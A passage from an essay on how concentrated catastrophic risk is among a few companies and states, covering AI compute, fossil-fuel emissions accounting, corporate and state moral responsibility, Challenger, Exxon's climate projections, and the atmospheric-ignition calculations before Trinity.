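Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to a warhead count, because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, so it takes at most four companies to reach half of the world total.

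However, the companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and in 2026 Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, its competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used for tasks such as choosing which posts appear in an Instagram feed. So the companies that decide what to train and release control less of the hardware than the ownership figures suggest.

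Computing power may become more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the chip industry may not be able to supply enough chips for that growth.

AI is nearly as concentrated by country as nuclear weapons are. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based partly on Epoch AI's data, gives the United States about 75% of computing power, China 15% and the European Union less than 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11%, measured by electrical power. The gap between the United States and China is narrower for leading models, at less than two to one, compared with at least five to one for computing power. American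 organisations released 50 such models in 2025 and Chinese organisations 30, according to Stanford University figures summarised in AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Index*.

Further up the supply chain, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC could obstruct the whole industry, so it has great power to prevent harm, but it doesn't decide what anyone trains. Such a position is a reason to give a company some forward-looking responsibility, though it is a poor reason to blame the company for what its customers build.

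Concentration at the frontier is also temporary, because capable models with freely downloadable weights follow the closed ones. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a similar gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The larger gap may be more realistic, since developers can tune a model to a public test. If these gaps persist, others will be able to download a model with similar capabilities less than a year after a company builds a dangerous one. The open-weight developers are also a small group, and running their largest models still takes expensive hardware. But once the weights are released, the number of people who could misuse them no longer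 depends on how many companies can train such a model.

The figures for dangerous pathogens are much less complete. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project at King's College London counted 69 laboratories at the highest biosafety level, BSL-4, in 27 countries. Of these, 51 were operating and the rest were under construction or planned. An earlier count by the same researchers found that government public health bodies ran roughly 60% of such laboratories, and universities and biodefence agencies about 20% each, so companies ran almost none. But nobody has a complete list of the far more numerous laboratories one level down, where scientists also handle dangerous pathogens. The horsepox synthesis for Tonix also took place outside a BSL-4 laboratory. The BSL-4 counts therefore don't show how concentrated risky biological work is.

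### One barrel, three bills

The carbon figures depend on which party is assigned the emissions. Many parties handle a barrel of oil, and an accountant can attribute its carbon to any of them. Warhead counts don't involve this choice, because each warhead stays in one arsenal.

Suppose a company pumps 100 barrels of oil in country A. People in A burn 10, and A exports the other 90 to country B. Drivers and households in B burn 30, and B's factories burn 60 to make washing machines, all of which go to families in country C. Burning a barrel releases 371.4 kg of carbon dioxide, so the 100 barrels release 37.1 tonnes.

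| Who gets the bill | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever extracted the oil | 37.1 t | 0 | 0 |
| The country where it was burned | 3.7 t | 33.4 t | 0 |
| The final consumer | 3.7 t | 11.1 t | 22.3 t |

Every row adds up to the same 37.1 tonnes. Country C is responsible for none of this if we count where the oil was burned, but for the largest share if we count final consumption. The company in A ranges from full responsibility to almost none, depending on the row, although its conduct is the same in all of them.

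The Carbon Majors figures use the first row. They accurately describe who extracted the carbon, and they link 32 companies to half of emissions. But consumers burned the fuel behind that half too, so the other half is not the whole of everyone else's share. If emissions from the same barrel are attributed in full to both the company and its customers, they are counted twice.

Attributing emissions to the companies that extract the fuel produces a short list because extraction involves fewer parties than any other stage of the supply chain. If emissions were attributed to the people who burn the fuel, the list would run to billions of names and show no concentration. Counting by producer isn't arbitrary, though, because a government that wants to limit emissions can deal with a few dozen producers far more easily than with every driver. That is a practical argument about who should act. Whether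 producers are also more to blame depends on how far consumers' choices excuse them.

### "We only meet demand"

The oil industry usually answers that it only meets demand that consumers create. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said at a White House meeting that oil "will be in demand for many, many, many decades to come", and the head of the American Petroleum Institute has promised a "Demand Decade", as Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports. Of the roughly 400 kg of emissions that Carbon Majors attributes to a barrel of oil, only about 27 kg come from the producer's own operations, which gives this view some support.

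One reply is that producers also work to keep demand high. InfluenceMap, which grades companies from A+ to F on how they try to influence climate policy, assessed nine of the ten largest investor-owned emitters in its database and seven of the ten largest state-owned ones. Five companies in each group scored D or worse. An article in The Conversation describes companies using cheap carbon credits to label fuel "carbon neutral", though fewer than 5% of offsets remove carbon from the air. Customers who believe the label have less reason to cut back on fuel.

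Governments that own oil and coal companies have done something similar on a larger scale. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but major producing countries blocked it. According to Inside Climate News, countries that opposed the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters. Their opposition makes it hard for these producers to claim that they merely follow demand, since the roadmap was a plan to reduce it.

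A lobbying grade shows which way a company lobbied, but not how much less fossil fuel would have been extracted without that lobbying. People wanted heat, light and transport long before there was an oil lobby, and some of today's demand would exist without one.

The other reply is that many consumers have no real alternative. Someone who lives in a suburb without buses and rents a flat with a gas boiler may understand global warming and still burn fuel every day, because the alternative is to lose a job or be cold. This person has limited control over how much fuel they burn, and control is one of the usual conditions for blame. The reply is strong for commuters but much weaker for people who take several holiday flights a year, so it can't excuse consumers as a group. The lack of alternatives is also at least as much a reason to hold governments responsible as oil companies, because governments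 plan the roads and write the building codes.

The objection is weaker outside fossil fuels. Consumers do not buy warheads. AI companies do have eager customers, but hundreds of millions of people started using AI chatbots only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, so much of the demand followed the supply.

### When the company belongs to the state

The largest fossil fuel producers are often both companies and arms of government. InfluenceMap classes a company as state-owned if the state controls more than 50% of its shares. If a government cut its stake from 51% to 49%, all of the company's emissions would be counted as investor-owned instead of state-owned, even if its managers, wells and customers stayed the same.

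Counting owners instead of companies also makes the industry look more concentrated. Eight of the 20 largest emitters in 2024 were Chinese state-controlled companies, which together accounted for about 17% of global emissions, four times Saudi Aramco's share. These companies are hardly independent of one another, but treating them as having a single owner is slightly inaccurate because provincial governments own several of them.

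Whether Coal India counts as a company or as part of the Indian state matters a great deal for deciding who should act on the risk, though it may not matter for the claim that a few institutions create most global risk, which covers both. With the dam, the ministry could refuse the company a licence. A government that owns the coal company collects its profits, sets its emission limits and represents it at climate summits, so there may be no separate authority to refuse it permission. Whether the law treats a state-owned company's acts as the state's own is a separate question. Campaigns aimed only at investor-owned companies also miss most of the problem, because those companies' products account for less than a quarter of current emissions.

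## Whether a corporation or a state can itself be responsible

ExxonMobil and Coal India each appear as a single name on a list of emitters, but each consists of many thousands of people, nearly all of whom will have left in forty years. Someone who blames ExxonMobil for its conduct in the 1980s may mean that certain managers did wrong, or that the company did wrong and is still to blame. If only the managers did wrong, it is harder to explain why today's company should answer for it. The same question came up with the dam, where the ministry seemed more blameworthy than the builder, provided that a ministry can be a moral agent.

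### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He was writing about governments, where an official can usually point to a superior who gave the order, a subordinate who supplied the facts or a committee that approved the plan.

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level, but the courts convicted nobody. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, and the case collapsed in 1990 because English law required them to find a senior manager who was personally guilty.

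List warns against inferring that the company must have been responsible because somebody must have been. People may get hurt in a freak stampede even though the pedestrians, the police and the town council did nothing wrong, and then nobody is responsible. The ferry company differs from the crowd only if it meets the conditions for responsibility itself. List requires three of the usual conditions for blame: knowledge (or reasonable access to it), control, and moral agency, which means being able to make moral judgements about one's choices and act on them. A crowd meets none of these. List thinks that a well-organised company or state can meet all three, and that future robots might too. Knowledge is the easiest condition to meet, since a large company can investigate the side effects of its products at least as well as any individual. It is harder to show that the company makes judgements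 and choices of its own.

### How a board can approve what its members reject

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have its own reasons for acting because it has an internal decision structure. The structure consists of a chart of who holds which position and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. In his example, three executives at Gulf Oil vote on whether to join a uranium cartel, using reports that many departments have written and revised. Even if one of them votes yes only to please a superior, French holds that Gulf joins for its own reasons, as long as the vote follows company procedures and the decision fits established company policy.

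A sceptic can answer that this is simply a decision three executives made in the company's name. List and Philip Pettit have a better argument, because they show that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members.

Suppose a three-person safety board decides whether a company may fill the reservoir behind a new dam. Filling it is safe only if the rock under the dam is sound and the spillway can carry the largest expected flood.

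| | Is the rock sound? | Is the spillway big enough? | Is it safe to fill the reservoir? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geologist | Yes | No | No |
| Hydrologist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The members of a group can each hold consistent views while the majority's views contradict each other. For example, all the members may agree that filling a reservoir is safe if the rock is sound and the spillway is big enough. Most may think the rock is sound, and most may think the spillway is big enough, yet most may still think it unsafe to fill the reservoir. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

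The board could vote only on the last question and refuse permission by two votes to one. But if it also had to publish its findings on the rock and the spillway, it couldn't tell the company what to fix. It could instead vote on the two conditions and derive the answer from them, but then it would have to approve a reservoir that two of its three members believe is unsafe. With a third condition, such as that the gates work, the board can end up approving a reservoir that every member believes is unsafe, because each member doubts a different condition. List gives an example with this structure, in which a court finds a defendant liable although every judge thinks the defendant is not.

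Such splits need not be rare. If each member independently had a 70% chance of saying yes to each condition, the pattern in the table would arise about 13% of the time. (The three sets of answers can be assigned to the members in six ways, each with a probability of 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21.) Real experts share evidence, so their answers are not independent. The problem is also not limited to one voting rule. List cites a general result that a democratic group deciding several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each one and remain consistent.

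If the dam fails after the board approves it, the geologist and the hydrologist can truthfully say they thought it was unsafe. List concludes that no general scheme can always distribute a group's responsibility among its members.

The example shows that the board's conclusion is not simply the sum of its members' conclusions, but it doesn't show that the members are blameless. They could see from the table that two of the three expected a disaster, and they could have stopped the procedure. Whoever wrote the rules could also have let any member with a serious doubt block the approval, which would be a sensible rule for a dam. List counts the design of an organisation among the things individuals can answer for. In an old organisation, however, the people who wrote the rules may have left long ago, and perhaps nobody there now has noticed what the rules can lead to.

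A board of three people who exchange reasons and vote looks something like a single agent, but a corporation with 100,000 employees, most of whom never vote on anything, looks much less like one.

### Can a company mean anything, or feel guilty?

Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that the case for a separate corporate agent rests on an elementary mistake about wholes and parts. A heap of stones can weigh a tonne although no single stone does, and nobody concludes that the heap is something apart from the stones. Similarly, a company can do something that no employee does alone without being an additional agent. Velasquez holds that individual members are always causally responsible for any corporate act, and that when we say a company intends something, we only speak "as if" it did.

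List's definition of an agent makes this reply more attractive than he would like. For List, an agent has representations of how things are, goals, and a capacity to act on both, and even a thermostat can count as a very simple one. A critic will say that a thermostat only behaves as if it wanted the room warmer. List answers that economists explain prices by treating firms as agents with beliefs and goals, and that Cold War theorists treated the United States and the Soviet Union the same way. If the best explanations in social science cannot do without such agents, we have some reason to think that they exist, though not a conclusive one, because a simplified model can be useful without being literally true.

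Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, gives a more concrete reason to believe that organisations exist. Australia could permit a coal mine through legislation, a court ruling or the routine application of an existing policy, and different officials would be involved each time. Australia's permitting the mine therefore cannot be identical to any one set of officials' actions. Collins also imagines a public servant who secretly campaigns against the mine at weekends but processes the paperwork for it on Monday. Australia's decision, rather than her own opinion of the mine, explains why she does this work.

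Collins treats an organisation's members as its physical parts, roughly as an engine and wheels are parts of a motorcycle. A bank's members include its directors, employees and shareholders, but not independent mortgage brokers. Collins contrasts this with the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's view that a corporation is simply its shareholders. Ludwig's view makes it easy to say who the company is, but most shareholders know little about how it runs, so it is hard to see how they could be to blame for an unsafe ferry.

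According to Santa Clara University's *Responsibility for Corporate Misconduct*, the business ethicist Amy Sepinwall holds that it makes sense to blame only those who can feel guilt, and that a corporation cannot. List also denies that corporations are conscious and concludes that they have no rights of their own, but he still holds them responsible. Collins argues that blame requires moral self-awareness, but that organisations have it. In Collins's view, when members feel guilty in their roles, the organisation literally feels guilty, much as a motorcycle gets its colour from its parts.

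The comparison is strained, because an engineer's guilt seems to belong to the engineer even if the company's conduct caused it. For a company that imposes large risks, the ability to take in criticism and change what it does probably matters more than whether it can feel guilt. A company can do that without feeling anything, if it has people whose job is to hear the criticism and rules that require it to take their findings into account. List would require a powerful organisation to show, before it is licensed to operate, that it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible.

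One can accept that proposal without settling what corporations are. A legislature can give a company the duty to inspect a dam whether or not the company has a mind. The dispute over what corporations are matters more for backward-looking responsibility, and above all for criminal law, which usually requires a guilty mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen complained in 1986 that both sides of the dispute encourage simplistic pictures of complex organisations.

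An Australian royal commission reported in 2019 that the country's biggest banks had forged signatures and charged fees to dead customers, and it blamed a culture of dishonesty and greed. But Collins explains that Australian courts can generally convict a company only if an employee, agent or officer committed an offence. Prosecutors have rarely used the law's provision on "corporate culture". Collins would blame organisations for their attitudes and character as well as their decisions. That would include a ferry company that never decided to be unsafe but didn't care enough about safety to check.

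### Whether officers escape

Garrett (1989) rejects the claim that a corporation's responsibility sometimes cannot, even in principle, be passed back to individuals. That claim supports holding the organisation itself responsible, which is attractive when no individual's fault seems large enough. Garrett observes that this would give liberals a legitimate target for their outrage and let conservatives insist that individual managers were innocent. It would also suit managers who want to avoid prosecution.

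Britain's Parliament responded to the ferry case with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Courts can now convict an organisation without proof that any one manager was guilty, if the way its senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of a gross failure of care. Under the act, an individual cannot be an accessory to corporate manslaughter, so a director faces prison only if prosecutors prove a separate offence.

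In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge over its 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. Most of that money was compensation for airlines. The Justice Department charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Perhaps no executive committed a crime, but after a company pays a large sum to end an investigation, its officers have little reason to find out whether any of them did.

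The philosophical case for holding a corporation responsible does not require excusing the people in it, because blaming the company does not reduce the blame its members can deserve. List says that individuals can still be responsible for carrying out what the organisation does, for authorising it, and for designing the organisation. Collins counts members as implicated if they enact a wrong, endorse it or fail to do something about it.

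A director may still argue that one vote made no difference. If a board of nine approves a dangerous plant by seven votes to two, any of the seven can truthfully say that the plant would have gone ahead without their vote. If this excused one of them, it would excuse all seven. List suggests asking instead whether a person's vote was a necessary part of some set of votes sufficient for the outcome. Five votes were enough to approve the plant, and each of the seven directors' votes was a necessary part of some set of five, so by this test each director contributed.

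Thompson also denied that everyone is excused when many people are involved. He thought that blaming the people at the top ignores how little they may control, and that blaming the whole group hides the differences between its members. He later proposed making particular people responsible in advance for designing an organisation and checking whether it works. This is the most useful answer to the ferry case. Nobody may have intended the company to be sloppy, but if a named director had been responsible for making sure that ferries sailed with their doors shut, investigators would have known whom to question. Naming people in advance could also make it easier to judge executives after an accident, as Japanese courts had to judge those who ran the Fukushima nuclear plant.

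### Where a fine lands

Courts cannot imprison a company, so they mostly fine it, and the money comes from people. If a company with a billion shares pays a $1 billion fine, each share should lose about $1 of value. Shareholders who sold before the scandal keep their profit, while those who bought afterwards bear the loss. If the company cuts staff to save money, a cleaner who knew nothing about the wrongdoing may lose more than the executive who approved it.

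The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished guilt from liability in 1968. One person can take on another's liability, as an insurer does, but not another's guilt. A fine that reduces the value of a pension fund therefore doesn't imply that the pensioners did wrong. Making people bear such a loss still needs a justification, and this is easier to give for shareholders than for staff, because shareholders receive the profits when a risk pays off, can lose only what they invested, and can vote out the directors. On Collins's account, the costs of an organisation's wrong should fall more heavily on members who had a part in it, which suggests a similar order.

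Courts can also choose penalties that harm fewer bystanders. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed that a convicted company issue new shares to a compensation fund instead of paying cash. If it had 100 million shares and issued 25 million more, the fund would own a fifth of the company and existing shareholders would lose a fifth of their stake. The company would keep the cash it needs for wages. List mentions restrictions on a company's operations and temporary or permanent bans. A ban addresses the danger more directly than a fine but can eliminate many jobs.

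When a government fines a state-owned company, such as a coal producer, it mostly moves money from one public account to another. If a foreign court imposes the fine, the owning country's citizens bear the cost.

### A new government and an old debt

A state can be responsible for what a previous government did because the obligation belongs to the state, and governments only act for it while they are in office. International law has long worked this way. Federico Tinoco, who had taken power in Costa Rica in a coup, lost it in 1919, and the restored government refused to honour his government's acts. The arbitrator William Howard Taft held in 1923 that a change of government did not release the state from its obligations, though he rejected Britain's claims in the case on other grounds.

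The philosophical argument for holding a state to its obligations after an election is that it is still the same organisation. Collins suggests that two structures at different times are the same organisation if the later one descends from the earlier one in the right way. An elected government takes over the ministries, treaties, tax revenue and warheads of the one before, and it would be strange if it could keep all of these and drop the obligations. The practical argument, which is at least as strong, is that no one could rely on a state's promise to clean up a test site or pay for a reactor accident if an election cancelled it.

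Continuity is harder to establish when the state itself breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations and ended up with the Soviet nuclear weapons, but many of the wells and mines behind Soviet emissions were in what are now other countries. Russia's inheritance of the weapons is not enough reason to hold it responsible for all of those emissions.

### Should citizens pay?

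A state pays what it owes largely with its citizens' money. If a state with 40 million adult citizens owes $10 billion for damage from a weapons programme, that comes to $250 for each of them. Those citizens include people who voted for the programme, people who marched against it and people born after it ended.

Collins (2018), in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, argues that members of an organisation share in its wrong unless they use their role to signal that they disavow it. On this view, citizens of a democracy do wrong if they support a wrongful policy or merely go along with it. This standard is very demanding, because a modern state has thousands of policies and a voter who objected publicly to every bad one would have little time for anything else.

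The political theorist Anna Stilz avoids this problem by separating payment from blame. In a 2011 article, she argues that a democratic state that protects its citizens' basic rights acts in their name, so they can owe a share of what it must pay, even for a policy they opposed. They pay because the state is theirs, much as a club member may have to contribute to a repair bill after voting against the party that caused the damage. But most citizens, unlike club members, never chose to join and would find it hard to leave.

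Avia Pasternak, in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), puts more weight on citizens' own attitudes. She argues that people who take part in their state intentionally, and not only because they have to, can fairly bear a share of its liabilities even if they are not personally to blame. Many subjects of a harsh dictatorship don't take part in this way. On either theory, it is easier to justify making French citizens share liability for harm from France's nuclear weapons than to justify the same for North Koreans and their state's weapons, although the North Korean state may be just as liable.

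Collins would ask citizens implicated in a wrong to pay more than the rest, but would also let the state charge others because they benefited or because they can help repair the damaged relationship. These other grounds matter for old emissions, since most of the people who decided on them are dead but their successors still use the railways and factories. In practice, a government with secret ballots cannot find out who supported what. Its taxes also fall on immigrants who cannot vote, whom Collins doesn't count as members of the state, and if it borrows the money, children will pay part of the bill. Taxing people according to their income is crude, but it at least keeps the cost from ruining anyone, and otherwise the victims often bear it.

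### The people inside

When an organisation is responsible, its members still have duties of their own, which differ according to what they can decide and what they know. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows this unusually well, because investigators reconstructed the decision to launch almost hour by hour. The accident was far from a global catastrophe, but a contractor, a government agency and a small group of experts had to decide about a danger that only some of them took seriously.

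Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that the rubber seals between the rocket's segments could fail and cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, he and his colleagues urged NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer, and a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without asking the engineers to vote, to tell NASA to go ahead. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

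Thiokol's recommendation was a corporate decision in French's sense, because the people with the authority to make it followed the company's procedures. That doesn't excuse the four managers, who had heard the warning and had the power to act on it. Boisjoly had helped build the rocket, so he was among the causes of the disaster, but by Collins's test he has a good excuse because he used his position to object. His colleague Allan McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A junior technician who had never seen the data on the seals would have been less responsible than any of them.

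In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat damage to the seals as normal as flights kept succeeding, while mostly following their own rules. On her account, this culture made the launch look reasonable to people who were not especially reckless. Her findings are a good reason to examine the organisation as well as the managers. They also show why an engineer's objection is so valuable, since it may be the only sign that others have grown used to a danger.

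Boisjoly testified before the presidential commission on the accident and gave it his documents. Colleagues shunned him, Thiokol cut him out of the redesign work, and he soon left. The company demoted McDonald after he testified, then restored him under pressure from Congress. It is hard to hold people to a duty to warn when they can expect this treatment.

Whistleblower laws typically protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or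 to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains a model and notices something alarming may therefore fall outside it, as may a contractor. An AI company's equivalent of Boisjoly would probably be protected only if the company had classed the job as safety work. The protection applies to reports to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports to journalists. In the European Union, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to breaches of the act from August 2026, which helps a wider range of workers but again depends on a breach.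 A US Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety.

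## What institutions knew and what they concealed

Blame usually requires that a party knew about a danger, as the dam's ministry did, or should have known. Ignorance is one of an organisation's best excuses, and a written warning like Boisjoly's removes it. Thiokol's managers may have misjudged the seals, but after July 1985 they could not claim that nobody had told them.

"Should have known" is the harder half of this condition. Suppose the dam company had skipped a rock survey that any competent builder would have done. It would not have known about the fault in the rock, but that ignorance would have been its own choice. In a 1983 article on culpable ignorance, the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read the research that would have warned him. If he is to blame, it seems to be for the earlier decision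 not to read. A sceptic can reply that he may not have realised that decision was wrong either, and that the same may be true of each earlier decision that led to it. This is a problem for judging individuals, but it matters less for a large company, which can employ people to look for dangers and often has minutes recording its decision not to pay for a study.

Large institutions control much of the evidence. People who live near a dam cannot drill into the rock under it, so they depend on what the company and the ministry choose to tell them.

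### Exxon's sixteen projections

In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines how accurate the company's forecasts were. The 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers it covers contained 16 temperature projections, which appeared in seven internal memos and five published papers between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and the other four came from other researchers.

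The study scored each projection in two ways. The first compared the predicted warming per decade with the warming that followed. The second compared predicted and observed warming relative to the change in the heat-trapping effect of greenhouse gases, so that a good climate model would not fail only because of a wrong guess about future emissions. A projection passed if it matched observations within the margin of error.

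On the first test, 10 of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some were high, middle and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. On the second test, the pass rate was 75% either way. This method favors vague forecasts, because a forecast with a wide margin of error is more likely to pass. The study therefore also used a "skill score", on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that the temperature never changes. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 academic and government projections from the same era. The company's projections predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for the academic and government ones.

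The company's public statements were very different. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2004 the company said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent warming. Between 1979 and 1985, its own scientists had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, announced that it had detected a human effect.

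ExxonMobil (2015) answered that it had done its research openly for nearly 40 years, with universities and the US government, and that activists had "cherry-picked" remarks by employees who knew the science was still developing. After the 2023 study, spokesman Todd Spitler said critics were presenting well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*).

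The reply about openness is partly right, because five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. Kemp's description of a company that buried its research is therefore too simple. But publishing in scientific journals doesn't answer the charge that the company told the public something else, since far more people hear what the head of an oil company says than read papers on climate models. The point about uncertainty is weaker, because the scientists' stated margins of error were similar to those of independent researchers and excluded zero human-caused warming.

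Ed Garvey, who worked on climate science for Exxon in the late 1970s, offers a different explanation in E&E News' *Exxon's own models predicted global warming. It ignored them*. He says the scientists did good work and the board did not listen. One of the researchers briefed Exxon's management committee in 1977, and a 1982 briefing containing one of the projections circulated widely among managers. It might be unfair to say that the company knew if only a few researchers had, but an organisation that pays for research and gives its top executives the results knows those results in any sense that matters for blame.

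Supran and colleagues are not neutral, since the Rockefeller Family Fund supported the study and two of its three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check which public statements they chose to quote, but it matters less for the scores, which anyone can verify by comparing the documents with the temperature record.

The finding that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists also means that governments had access to the same knowledge, so the knowledge condition doesn't single out the oil companies. ExxonMobil differs because it publicly contradicted its own scientists' findings. Drivers who believed the company were less to blame than those who had read the science, though nobody can say exactly how much petrol it sold because of that belief. The evidence may still be useful in climate lawsuits. According to Mongabay's *Science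 lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, the climate scientist Justin Mankin wants plaintiffs to combine it with estimates of damage.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a danger that hardly anyone outside their project could have known about. At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked what a nuclear explosion would do to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to take the train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did some calculations and found the idea "just incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

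The fullest known version of the calculation is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Burning can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The air loses energy mainly because hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

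Since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that any two nuclei energetic enough to touch would react and release close to the maximum possible energy. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes them calling this "disquieting." No bomb under consideration could get near that temperature. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts the actual heating of the atmosphere at a few million degrees.

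The report is strong evidence that the danger was never real, but it dates from 1946, a year after the Trinity test, and remained secret until 1979. The people who approved the test relied on earlier versions of the calculation. They also had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, which were first made in the 1950s with an accelerator at Oak Ridge. The measured rate was lower than the one in the report. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, later recalled that nobody had told him directly what the data were for.

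The decision lay with a few physicists and the officials above them. According to Bethe, even Compton never saw the calculations, which is why the subject continued to trouble him. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the group with taking the question seriously but notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists badly wanted their country to have the bomb. Nobody consulted the rest of the world, whose air was equally at stake. The public debate came later. Three atomic bombs had already gone off by the time Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

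A better-known part of the story, that Compton set a limit on the acceptable chance of destroying the world, is much less reliable. The novelist Pearl Buck reported it in 1959 after interviewing him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives Buck's figure as three in a million, while Horgan writes that Compton calculated odds slightly below one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. The figure has no visible basis in LA-602, which compares rates of energy and contains no probability. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

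If Compton did set such a limit, it would need a strong justification. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would never be born. One could argue that ending the war sooner was worth that risk, but it is hard to see why Compton should have been the one to decide.

Kemp's claim that scientists could not rule out ignition is true in that they lacked measurements, but Bethe said he was completely certain before the test that it would not happen. Such certainty is open to question. Ord compares it with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got about 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is imperfect, since the Bravo team left out a source of energy while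 LA-602 overstated one, but overstating a known reaction does not protect against one that nobody has thought of. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to argue against going ahead and a separate group to analyse the problem from scratch. Both could have worked in secret, so secrecy is a weak excuse for doing neither.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax after spores escaped from a military laboratory. The government concealed the leak. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away hospital records. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting that it was probably breaking the treaty.

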